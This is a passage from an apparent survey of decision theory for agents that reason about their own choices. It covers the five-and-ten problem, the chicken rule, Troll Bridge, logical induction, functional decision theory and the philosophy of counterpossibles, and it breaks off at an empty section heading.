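The margin is useful because a proof can use a contradiction about a choice without stating that the agent won't make that choice. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From a brain scan, we might prove that the agent will picture only a 5. We can also prove that if it takes the ten, it will picture a 10. From these two facts, we can derive any payoff for taking the ten. A perfect predictor could play the same role as the mental picture. The post concludes that the rule is a "hack" that blocks one contradiction without providing a way to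 construct counterfactuals.

This objection doesn't work against the oracle agent. The two facts about the picture imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, so PA proves that too, and the rule applies. The objection does work against an agent with a limited search, which might find the two facts but not the conclusion. Garrabrant makes the same point in a comment under *Decision Theory*. A prover that picks proofs at random might miss "I take the five" but find "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2", and then use that to complete the argument by Löb's theorem. A margin of 100 symbols covers some of these cases, but not all.

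A commenter on the 2023 proposal added that versions of UDT written in provability logic don't need the rule. Provability logic has a symbol for "PA proves" but leaves out the rest of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it captures everything PA can prove about provability that can be expressed in this limited language, and an algorithm can determine whether any formula is a theorem. We can therefore calculate what these agents do, even though the agents themselves would need an oracle.

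These versions go through the outcomes from best to worst, like the procedure Soares and Fallenstein describe. Explosion can therefore affect the ranking only if the agent gets the best outcome anyway. This gives the agent much of the chicken rule's protection without a separate instruction.

### A world that penalizes the rule

The chicken rule keeps every action consistent, but it does so by way of the strange models described above. A world program can exploit this:

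```
def world():
    if agent() == 5: return 5
    if PA proves "agent() is not 10": return 0
    return 10
```

An agent that uses the chicken rule takes the five, although the ten seems clearly better. Taking the ten yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and a sound theory can't prove that about an agent that takes the ten. A program that simply returns 10 therefore gets 10.

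Let Y be the statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves Y and that the agent takes the ten.
2. The agent took the ten either because PA refuted this action or because it had the highest provable payoff.
3. In the second case, PA refuted neither action, so each has only one provable payoff. These are 0 for the ten, by Y, and 5 for the five. The agent would have taken the five, so this case is impossible.
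4. PA therefore refuted taking the ten, and the world pays 0. So Y is true.

This shows that PA proves □Y → Y, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Y. The agent finds a payoff of 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it takes the five. But PA never refutes taking the ten, so the line that returns 0 never runs. Y is provable because the agent takes the ten only in models where the oracle reports a refutation of that action, and in those models the world returns 0. The version that goes through outcomes from best to worst makes the same mistake.

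One possible defense is that this world is unfair, because the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent and not just on what the agent does. A stronger theory may also help in this world, though one can write a similar world for that theory. The example is troubling because the agent gets no warning. If an action had a high payoff only when PA was consistent, PA would prove no payoff for it, and the agent could tell that it didn't know what the action led to. Here the agent finds exactly one payoff for each action and has no reason to doubt either.

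Decision theorists have also described "evil" problems, which can be built to defeat any decision procedure. For a given procedure R, the environment computes what R would do in this same problem, then gives second prize to any agent that does the same and first prize to any agent that does something else. R always gets second prize, while some very simple programs get first. The problem is fair in the usual sense because the payoff depends only on the agent's action. Therefore, no procedure does best in every fair problem.

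A more encouraging result holds for the versions of UDT in provability logic. If the logic can prove that a problem is fair, we can add a finite list of true axioms to PA so that UDT does best in that problem. This is consistent with the existence of evil problems, because each one is built to defeat a particular agent, and adding axioms produces a different agent.

R's failure is also easier to excuse than the chicken rule's. If R had chosen differently, the world would have predicted that choice too and still paid second prize, so R had no better action. The agent that uses the chicken rule could apparently have gotten $10 by taking the ten, but a valid proof led it to take the five.

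## Options as uncertainty about one's own choice

The chicken rule stops an agent from proving what it will do by having it act contrary to any such proof. Most agents don't need this rule, because they start deliberating without having worked out what they will do. On an *epistemic* account of options, meaning one based on what the agent knows, an action is an option as long as the agent hasn't ruled it out. Taking the five can therefore be an option even if PA can prove that the agent won't take it.

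One version, the epistemic criterion, lets an agent suppose anything that it doesn't explicitly know to be false. Someone who wonders whether 3,871 is prime can reason that, if it is, then 3 × 3,871 = 11,613 has exactly four divisors. The supposition contradicts arithmetic, since 3,871 is 7 × 553, but it causes no problem until the person finds the factors, because nothing they know conflicts with it. Similarly, an agent that is still deliberating can suppose "my program returns 5".

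The criterion determines what an agent may suppose, but not what it should infer from that supposition. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that hasn't ruled out taking the ten can't use the principle of explosion to prove that the ten pays nothing, but it still finds a spurious proof of this through Löb's theorem.

Another version compares options to a road seen from high up. A car approaching a junction seems able to turn either way, but a closer view shows that its lane only leads right. *Logical counterfactuals and the cooperation game* similarly argues that, given everything that happened, nothing else was possible, so an account of options has to start from the agent's limited knowledge.

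Jessica Taylor has described the boldest version, counterfactual nonrealism, which Demski discusses in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it gets, and there is no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Before acting, the agent can look for material conditionals that guarantee a payoff for each action, and take the action with the best guarantee, as Slepnev's proof-searching agent does. Once the agent knows what it did, every conditional about the other actions is vacuously true, so the conditionals are useful only until then.

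A critic can object that ignorance isn't necessary. Someone who knows which square a tic-tac-toe program will choose can still use only the rules of the game, as the chess program does, to work out what would follow if the program chose a corner. Only the facts used in the reasoning matter, then, and an agent could in principle set aside something it knows.

### What a deliberator must leave open

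Philosophers of free will have asked whether people who believe in determinism contradict themselves when they deliberate. They think the facts already settle what they will do, so all but one of their options conflict with those facts. Tomis Kapitan replied that deliberators need only presume that each option is consistent with what they already believe. They can believe that the facts settle their choice without knowing what they will choose.

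This reply faces a difficulty when an agent knows its own source code, because the agent's beliefs then logically imply what it will do. Derk Pereboom's version handles this case. It requires the agent to be uncertain whether it will take an option, but allows the option to conflict with something the agent regards as settled, as long as the agent doesn't believe that they conflict.

An example from Peter van Inwagen shows that deliberation requires more than uncertainty. A person in a room with two doors knows that one is locked, but not which. They can deliberate about which door to try, but hardly about which door to leave by. Kapitan and Pereboom therefore also require deliberators to believe that they would do whatever they decided to do.

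Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks how a decision theory should describe the options of an agent with limited knowledge. Suppose you find a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. It is in fact a blueberry, so you can eat a blueberry. But if the theory lists "eat a blueberry" as an option, the calculation leaves out the risk of poisoning, and eating the berry looks safe even if you are almost sure it is poisonous. An option should therefore contain no information that the agent is unsure of.

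An option must also be specific enough to distinguish each available act from the others. A marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind is choosing among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints, and he couldn't describe any of them with certainty. Replacing acts with decisions doesn't solve this. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, argues that your options are typically the decisions you are certain you can make. Schwarz objects that the marksman can't describe his decisions any better than his movements, and that people can be unsure what they have decided.

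Schwarz instead gives each possible decision a bare label. In a robot, the label L* might stand for a particular motor command. L* has no logical connection to any ordinary statement about the world, including "I move left". The robot learns from experience that, say, it moves left 80% of the time after choosing L* and otherwise stays where it is.

The labels also make every option consistent. L* implies nothing about the robot's code, so the robot can suppose L* without contradiction even if it knows its code. But if the robot also works out that it will choose a different command, it may give L* a probability of zero, so the labels don't guarantee that it can evaluate every option.

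### Whether agents can assign probabilities to their own acts

If options are a matter of uncertainty, it seems natural to attach probabilities to them. Several philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can usefully do so. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends two claims:

- While choosing, an agent must regard each option as a serious possibility.
- The agent should not assign any probability to taking a particular option.

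The first claim is close to the epistemic account, but the second would rule out many of the methods that rely on it.

The main argument for the second claim involves betting. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and somebody offers a bet that pays $10 if the diner orders red. The diner can order red, so the bet is a sure gain at any price below $10. If the price people will pay for a bet measures their confidence, the diner is already certain of ordering red. White is then no longer a serious possibility, and the diner's rules for choosing have nothing left to rule out.

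Levi concludes that an agent who wants its rules for choosing to make any difference cannot use probabilities for its own acts to calculate the value of its options, which makes these probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" of deliberation. He doesn't claim that assigning them is contradictory. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that probabilities for acts play no role in a decision, since people choose the act they like best, however likely they were to choose it.

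Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that bets are a bad measure of confidence in an event when they affect that event. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he had a million-dollar bet on it, he might still be awake at 5 a.m. A bet on one's own choice similarly interferes with that choice. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, had also concluded that probabilities and betting rates are not so tightly connected.

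Rabinowicz added that an agent who isn't sure of ordering red after taking the bet has a reason to refuse it. Levi answered that the diner chooses the wine and the bet as a package, so this doubt cannot arise. His answer describes the example fairly but weakens the argument, because the price then shows that the diner controls the order and is little evidence of what the diner expected before deciding.

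Hájek also points out that an agent can be certain of choosing rationally without knowing which choice is rational. A program might know that it always takes the more valuable option, yet need a long computation to identify it. During the computation, the inferior option is still a serious possibility. An ideal reasoner would see the answer at once and so would have nothing to deliberate about.

Refusing to assign probabilities to one's own options also has awkward consequences for other beliefs. Suppose someone is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife's worrying either. Or suppose someone is choosing between two universities when one raises its salary offer by $10,000. We would naturally think they are now more likely to accept that offer, even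 before they have finished deliberating.

The philosopher James Joyce rejects Levi's second claim but thinks that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price (2019) therefore argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that the two sides disagree mostly about words. If we define beliefs as whatever an agent's choices among bets reveal, the agent has no beliefs about its current choice. But we could easily extend the definition. For example, if a person's phone estimated the probability of everything they might do, the person and phone together would have probabilities for the current choice, even if the person alone had none.

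*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a thought experiment that helps explain why both sides seem partly right. Neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts, and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. But you haven't decided to walk, because you based your prediction on evidence that you will walk rather than on reasons to walk. You can therefore assign a probability to your own act without having decided what to do.

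Spohn is right that how likely an act is should not count for or against it. But some decision procedures still need that probability to work out what an act would lead to.

### Actions with probability zero

Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news of taking them would be. To evaluate an action *a*, it uses the expected payoff conditional on *a*:

```
value(a) = sum over payoffs u of  u * P(a and u) / P(a)
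```

This formula divides zero by zero for an action the agent is certain it won't take, so the agent can't compare that action with the others.

A tiny positive probability makes the value defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it will take the five. It thinks that it would take the ten only in a moment of confusion, and that a bill it took while confused would probably be a worthless fake. It divides the remaining 0.1% as follows:

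- It takes the ten and gets $10: 0.01%
- It takes the ten and gets nothing: 0.09%

The value of taking the ten is then 10 × 0.0001 / 0.001 = $1. The agent takes the five, as it expected, and never finds out that the ten is genuine.

Random exploration addresses both problems by making the agent try every option occasionally. Suppose the agent faces the two bills repeatedly, and in 1% of rounds it flips a fair coin to decide which one to take. It then has at least a 0.5% chance of taking each bill in any round. An agent that starts out convinced that the ten is worthless will take it by chance after about 200 rounds on average. It then sees that the ten pays $10, and can switch.

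From then on, the agent takes the ten in 99.5% of rounds and the five in 0.5%, for an average of 0.995 × $10 + 0.005 × $5 = $9.975. Exploration costs it 2.5 cents a round, and it now values both bills correctly.

Exploration can be dangerous. Demski notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an exploring agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it. The agent also learns only what happens when it acts at random, which may differ from what happens when it acts deliberately, as in the earlier example of independent slips in Newcomb's problem.

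Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from a ratio. An agent could then have a definite expectation about what would happen if it took the five, even if it gave that action a probability of zero. This removes the division by zero, but it leaves open where the expectation should come from.

### Probabilities for unfinished computations

Ordinary probability theory cannot easily represent a deterministic agent's uncertainty about its own output. The agent's code logically implies its output, and the usual axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that obeyed them perfectly would be certain of its output from the start if it knew its code and its theory settled the output.

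*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted. It works like a market. Each day the algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement, and the share is worth $1 if the statement is true. The traders are reasonably fast programs that look for patterns in the prices. The algorithm sets the prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

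The prices serve as probabilities. A statement's price approaches $1 if PA proves it, zero if PA refutes it, and some value in between if PA does neither. The algorithm can also give sensible prices long before a computation finishes. If no fast trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is even" will settle near 50 cents, although the digit is mathematically determined.

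A deterministic agent can treat "my program returns 5" like a statement about a distant digit it has not yet computed. This makes precise the idea that an action is open until the agent works out its choice. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that such uncertainty can follow definite rules.

Treating options as uncertainty about one's own choice does not remove the need for exploration. If the agent takes the ten every time, traders will notice and the price of "the agent takes the five" will approach zero. The traders' predictions about what the five would pay are then almost never tested, so a bad one can go uncorrected.

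### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents a problem, worked out by Sam Eisenstat, in which uncertainty about one's own choice gives surprisingly little protection. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 for wading through the stream instead.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. This closely resembles the earlier example in which PA wrongly connects an action to a bad payoff. An agent that needs proof that crossing is safe understandably won't cross, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. We might expect an agent that weighs probabilities to do better.

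Consider an agent that is certain of everything PA proves, and gives zero probability only to what PA refutes. It follows these rules in order:

1. If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
2. If the probability of not crossing is zero, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected payoff. If there is a tie, don't cross.

The first two rules are a version of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule, which the troll considers a dumb reason.

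If the agent were 99% confident that crossing was safe, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it would cross. But let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves T and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of T, so under the third rule crossing would be worth −10 and not crossing would be worth 0. The agent did not cross because of that rule.
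3. The second rule never leads to crossing, so the agent crossed because of the first.
4. The troll therefore blew up the bridge, and the agent got −10. So T is true.

PA has now proved that if PA proves T, then T is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T. The agent is certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it wades through the stream instead.

The severity of the disaster makes no difference. If being blown up lowered the agent's score by only a millionth of a point, the same argument would still stop it from crossing to gain 10, because it is sure that crossing would end badly. A cautious agent would instead weigh the small chance that its reasoning was faulty.

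Random exploration doesn't help if the troll counts it as another dumb reason. Every exploratory crossing then ends badly, and the argument still works, with one more case. According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the proof and starts refusing to cross.

Simpler agents can also have trouble with a troll that punishes exploration. An agent that learns only from rewards may never cross if it starts out pessimistic, but if it starts out optimistic it will keep crossing, because its ordinary crossings go well. The logical agent refuses to cross no matter how optimistic it was at the start.

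One commenter thought the agent's refusal to cross was sane. The agent reasons that if it crossed, something would have to be wrong with its logic, and then the bridge would blow up. Demski replied that chess players considering an unusual move should work out where it leads, without first assuming that they must have gone mad to play it. Otherwise they might avoid a move only because it looks insane, which it does only because they avoid it.

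Another reader objected that Löb's theorem concerns everything PA can prove, whereas a limited agent finds only some of those proofs. According to the post, the agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. That is plausible, but the post omits the detailed proof for logical induction.

### A proposed way across the bridge

Demski's proposed escape separates two numbers that evidential decision theory treats as the same. One is the agent's conditional expectation, the payoff it would expect on learning that it had crossed. The other is the value it uses to choose. In the argument above, a proof of T lowers the conditional expectation to −10, which automatically lowers the value used to choose, and Demski wants to break that link.

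Suppose the agent values crossing at 10 and has not calculated that figure from its conditional expectations. The argument then fails:

1. Suppose that PA proves T. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
2. The value it uses to choose can stay at 10, so it may still cross for an ordinary reason.
3. The troll then leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10.

PA can therefore no longer show that a proof of T would make T true, so it cannot prove T this way. Without such a proof, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10. The two numbers differ only under a supposition that never comes true.

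Demski wants the values an agent uses to choose to match its conditional expectations in practice, because if they differ, somebody can offer the agent a series of bets on which it is sure to lose money. In a discussion of Taylor's view, Demski also suggested that treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek does, could let an evidential agent avoid both the Troll Bridge and five-and-ten problems.

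A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two numbers differ. Demski answers that this troll would be punishing everyone who decides differently from evidential decision theory, so the agent would no longer be missing a safe crossing.

The proposal is incomplete because it needs rules that make the two numbers agree in the long run without forcing them to agree in every supposition, and Demski acknowledges in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he had not yet constructed any. The proposal does identify the step that has to fail, which is the inference from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross".

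### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work on idealized learning agents treats uncertainty about one's own actions as a normal part of learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that, like joint AIXI, predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent doesn't know at first what kind of program it is, and learns about itself as it learns about everything else.

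This can change how the agent behaves towards others. If another player might be running a similar algorithm, the agent's own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate too. The paper argues that self-predicting agents can therefore cooperate in ways unavailable to agents that treat their actions as separate from the world. But an agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also have its learning distorted, at least along some sequences of actions, as Wyeth and Hutter's result about joint AIXI showed.

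*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. The claim is false if the agent is a program that halts and the observer only watches, because the observer can run a copy of the program. It can be true if the observer has to announce the prediction first, because the agent may be programmed to do the opposite. An agent that predicts its own choice can face a similar problem, because its prediction may affect what it does.

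### Open to one observer and closed to another

Taylor raised an objection to counterfactual nonrealism that applies to epistemic accounts in general. An action that one observer considers possible may be ruled out by another who knows more. Suppose a robot takes action X and later learns its own source code. It simulates the code and finds that, given what it had observed, the code could only return X. Action Y was an option given what the robot knew while deliberating, but not given what it knows after the simulation.

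Treating options as uncertainty about one's own choice makes it hard to evaluate choices. An engineer who knows the robot's code may want to say that Y would have been better, but for the engineer, every material conditional of the form "if the robot takes Y, then..." is vacuously true. Two observers with different knowledge may also disagree about which actions were options. Taylor came to prefer an approach on which the robot would have had different code if it had taken Y.

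A defender of the epistemic account can reply that we often reason from a state of knowledge that we no longer have. "If it had rained, we would not have come" makes good sense as what the speakers would have predicted that morning, but little sense as a prediction now that they know they came. The engineer could likewise reason from what the robot knew before it chose.

But the robot may have known too little or believed something false. If it took the five because it thought the ten was worthless, it chose well given its beliefs, and an engineer who adopted those beliefs would have to approve. To criticize the choice, the engineer has to keep what they know about the payouts while setting aside what they know about the robot's action. The robot's ignorance doesn't determine which knowledge the engineer should keep and which they should set aside.

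## Reasoning directly about a logically impossible choice

An engineer who knows a robot's code and which bill it took may still want to say how much the robot would have gained by taking the other one. The most direct approach is to keep the code fixed and ask what would follow if it returned something else. If the program takes no input, this means supposing a logical falsehood.

Some suppositions of this kind seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein mention P = NP, the hypothesis that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. If P = NP, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This conditional would still seem right if somebody proved P ≠ NP, even though its "if" part would then contradict a theorem.

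### Changing a function's output everywhere

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, build a decision theory on suppositions about logically impossible choices. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both work out 6288 + 1048 and display 7336, although neither affects the other. If we suppose the sum were 7337, we should suppose both displays would show 7337. They say the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. Functional decision theory (FDT) changes everything that depends on the agent's function in this way and leaves everything else unchanged. The choices of two copies in a prisoner's dilemma therefore change together, as do the action and the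 prediction in Newcomb's problem.

Not everything that correlates with the agent's action changes. Imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. An agent values smoking at 1,000 and avoiding cancer at 1,000,000. Smoking would be bad news about the lesion, so standard evidential decision theory advises against it. But a lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so FDT keeps the probability of cancer at some fixed value *p*:

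- Refrain: 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*)
- Smoke: 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + 1,000

The FDT agent smokes. To reach this answer, it needs to know that the cancer stays put when its function's output changes and that a prediction would not. Yudkowsky and Soares put this information in a graph, where arrows show which facts depend on which:

```
value(a) = expected payoff after setting the node
           "output of my decision function" to a
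```

Setting the node is an intervention like those in causal decision theory, except that the node stands for a mathematical fact instead of a physical act. The graph for the five-or-ten world has an arrow from agent() to world(). Setting agent() to 5 gives a payoff of 5, and setting it to 10 gives 10, so FDT ranks the bills correctly.

But someone has to supply the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operation that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to a scenario where that sentence is true, but they write that it isn't clear how to define one. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but there was no such method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

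An agent might try to avoid the problem by asking what would happen if it used a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the action, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting that this function behaves like the substitute, which brings back the impossible supposition.

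They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This comparison fits an agent that hasn't yet worked out its choice, but an agent that has is more like a mathematician who has already read a proof of the conjecture.

### The view that every such statement is true

On Stalnaker and Lewis's analysis, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part is true in all the closest possible worlds where its "if" part is true. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds, so there can be no counterexample. Every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is therefore true, and this view is called vacuism.

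Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends vacuism with several arguments. The simplest is:

1. If P cannot be true without Q, then if P were true, Q would be true.
2. An impossible P cannot be true at all, so it cannot be true without Q.
3. Therefore, if P were true, Q would be true, whatever Q is.

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject line 1, which is an attractive link between counterfactuals and necessity.

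On this view, "if the program 'return 10' returned 5, the world program would return 5" is true, and so is the same sentence with a million in place of the last 5, so an agent can't use these statements to rank the two bills. Williamson grants that some counterpossibles look false, but attributes this to a rule of thumb that people use without reflection. Roughly, they take "if P, then Q" to exclude "if P, then not Q", which works well except when P is impossible.

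Williamson also stresses that a statement can be true even when we aren't entitled to rely on it. Since Fermat's Last Theorem is a necessary truth, vacuism implies that if the theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing this conditional, because he had no way to know it was true before he proved the theorem.

A vacuist can therefore accept that agents compare options sensibly. An agent can rank its actions by the conditionals it can establish before it knows what it will do, as the proof-searching agents do. But since all conditionals about its untaken actions are true, the ranking depends on which conditionals the agent can establish.

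### Worlds where the impossible happens

The main rival view adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. Nolan (1997) argues in *Impossible Worlds* that they help us reason about the impossible much as possible worlds help us reason about the possible. Berto and Jago (2019) likewise hold that we can suppose impossible things without becoming totally incoherent.

An example from Nolan concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. If he had secretly succeeded, would sick children in the mountains of South America have cared? It seems clear that they would not, but both answers are true under vacuism.

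Kocurek and Jerzak set out the usual semantics in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*. An impossible world is the set of sentences that are true there. The truth of a complex sentence need not depend on the truth of its parts, so "P and Q" can be true at such a world while P is not. A contradiction can therefore be true there without making everything else true. The counterfactual "if P were true, Q would be true" holds if Q is true at all the closest worlds where P is true, whether or not those worlds are possible. Nolan's proposal requires every possible world to be closer than any impossible one, so counterfactuals with possible antecedents keep their usual truth values.

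In the five-or-ten world, the agent actually takes the ten and gets $10. Here are three impossible worlds where the same code returns 5:

| agent() | world() | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | The payout rule |
| 5 | 10 | The amount the agent actually wins |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | Neither |

If the world in the first row is closest, taking the five would have paid $5 and the ranking is correct. If the world in the second row is closest, the two bills are worth the same. Most people would surely pick the first, because they care more about keeping general rules than particular results. But we can use the semantics to decide what to do only once we know which worlds are close.

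In Newcomb's problem, it is harder to say which impossible world is closest. One candidate changes the action but keeps the prediction, while another changes both, so that the same code still always gives the same output. Causal decision theorists and their critics could both accept impossible worlds and still disagree about which of these is closer.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, object that many accounts treat all impossibilities alike. They argue that gold would still be a metal if it had atomic number 50, and that we can conclude this by classical reasoning even though gold necessarily has atomic number 79. Their system separates worlds that obey classical logic, some of which violate such necessities, from worlds where logic itself fails. An extended version always includes at least one world for evaluating a counterfactual, so an impossible "if" part no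 longer makes the counterfactual automatically true.

Putting "this program returns 5" in the orderly region requires giving up an axiom of arithmetic or some step in the program's run, since classical logic derives a contradiction if we keep them all. Huang and Wen's system limits which worlds count as relevant, but it has no procedure for deciding which axiom or step to give up.

### Shifting the meaning of logical words

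Kocurek and Jerzak accept that some counterpossibles are false, but they see a problem with impossible worlds where logic fails. When we describe an imaginary situation, we use our own language. If people had used "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for different objects, Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus, because we use both names for Venus. Similarly, a world where people use "not" differently is not a world where a statement and its negation, in our sense of "not", are both true. If "not" and "and" keep their classical meanings, everything follows from a contradiction.

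They conclude that a counterfactual with a logically impossible "if" part is trivially true unless the supposition changes what the logical words mean. One of their examples is the supposition that the Liar sentence, which says of itself that it is not true, is both true and not true. It sounds wrong to conclude that the moon would then be green cheese, but only because we reinterpret "not" and "and" according to some other logic, under which the supposition is coherent.

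Kocurek and Jerzak suggest extending this account to other counterpossibles, but that would not help much with the two bills. Suppose we make "agent() = 5" true by letting the numeral "5" stand for ten. Then "world() = 5" is also true and "world() = 1,000,000" is false, which sounds like the right answer. But the agent is still holding the ten-dollar bill, and the payoff called "5" is ten dollars. Reinterpreting the words therefore gives a sensible-sounding conditional about the bill the agent took, but the engineer wanted to know about the bill it didn't take.

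### Graphs of logical facts

FDT's graph could in principle provide what the semantics leaves out. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a graph for the prisoner's dilemma between copies. Arrows run from a node for the algorithm agent() to each player's action, and from the actions to the payoff. Changing the algorithm's node changes both actions.

They name two obstacles to drawing the graph. Somebody has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out, and somebody has to recognize when two processes carry out the same algorithm. The second can be hard because the opponent's program may be in another programming language or deliberately scrambled. If the opponent copies the agent only 80% of the time, the graph also needs a node for whatever determines when it copies.

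The other obstacle is specifying how a change to agent() should affect other algorithms. An algorithm whose code is "do what agent() does" should obviously change too, but it is less obvious what should happen to algorithms that correlate with agent() without referring to it.

Ordinary logic doesn't provide the arrows of a causal graph, which point from events to the events they produce. Given the code of the agent that returns 10 if 10 > 5, "10 > 5" implies "agent() = 10", but "agent() = 5" also implies that 10 is not greater than 5. When we suppose that the agent returns 5, we want that to change the payoff without changing arithmetic, and the implications alone don't distinguish these two effects.

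Bunthut (2020), in *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, tries to formalise them using a graph without arrows. Every statement is a node, and a line joins two statements if one step of inference turns either into the other. A proof is then a path from a trivial truth to the statement proved. To suppose a statement is false, we would like to block the paths through its node.

Blocking a single statement achieves nothing, because the same proofs can go through its double negation. Bunthut therefore blocks a set of statements, chosen so that every proof of the original conclusion passes through at least one of them. This gives definite answers for some sets. But an agent that supposes "I take the five" starts with a single statement, and Bunthut did not find a rule for choosing the corresponding set.

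### Short proofs and long proofs

The lengths of proofs might determine what would follow from a choice, in place of the arrows in a causal graph. Garrabrant conjectured that when "if P, then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P, then not Q", Q would be true if P were true.

The conjecture is plausible for a million-line agent that takes the ten. "If the agent takes the five, it gets $5" has a short proof from the payout rule. Proving that it would get some other amount requires refuting "the agent takes the five", which may mean following a million lines of code. For the program "return 10", however, both proofs take only a few lines, so neither is much shorter and the conjecture doesn't apply.

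The conjecture turned out to be false. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses the example discussed earlier, where action 2 pays 5 and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The world program stays the same, but the agent's search now has a limit:

```
def agent():
    if some PA proof of at most N symbols ends in
       "if agent() = 1, then world() = 10": return 1
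    return 2
```

PA still has a short proof that action 1 yields 0, by the same argument as before. If the agent takes action 1, its search must have succeeded, so PA proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. The proof includes the number N but not the steps of the search, so its length grows only about as fast as the number of digits in N.

The statement "if agent() = 1, then world() = 10" has no proof of N symbols or fewer. If it did, the agent would find the proof and take action 1, and by the argument above PA would be inconsistent. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. PA can prove that the agent doesn't take action 1 by going through the whole failed search, and the conditional then follows vacuously. So the conditional does have a proof, but it is longer than N symbols.

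We can make the difference as large as we like by choosing a large N. The conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. In the original version, where the agent's search has no limit, PA doesn't prove the conditional about 10, because there are models of PA in which the statement that PA is inconsistent is true, and in those models the agent takes action 1 and gets 0.

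The post traces the problem to the first step of the short proof, which reasons from the agent's action back to the search that caused it. This inference is valid, but it runs from effect to cause, which is the wrong direction for working out what an action would lead to. Intervening on the action in a causal graph would cut its link to the search, but a proof has no equivalent operation.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding the facts we want to keep as axioms. For this example, we add "PA is consistent" and "agent() = 1". Together with PA, these axioms are contradictory, so they prove every statement. But we can still give each statement a score, which is near 1 if its shortest proof is much shorter than the shortest proof of its negation.

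"world() = 10" now follows almost immediately from the code and the two new axioms. The obvious proof of "world() = 0" is much longer because it has to use Gödel's theorem. "world() = 10" gets a score near 1, as it should, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to this version too.

The post also points out that before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently with axioms for sets that lead to a contradiction in a few steps. Scores based on proof length don't capture this ability, because a short proof of a contradiction keeps every score away from 0 and 1. *Counterfactual Induction* later built scores of this general kind into a variant of logical induction. This variant gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, though the failed conjectures show that such answers can still be wrong when they are based on proof length.

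### What to hold fixed

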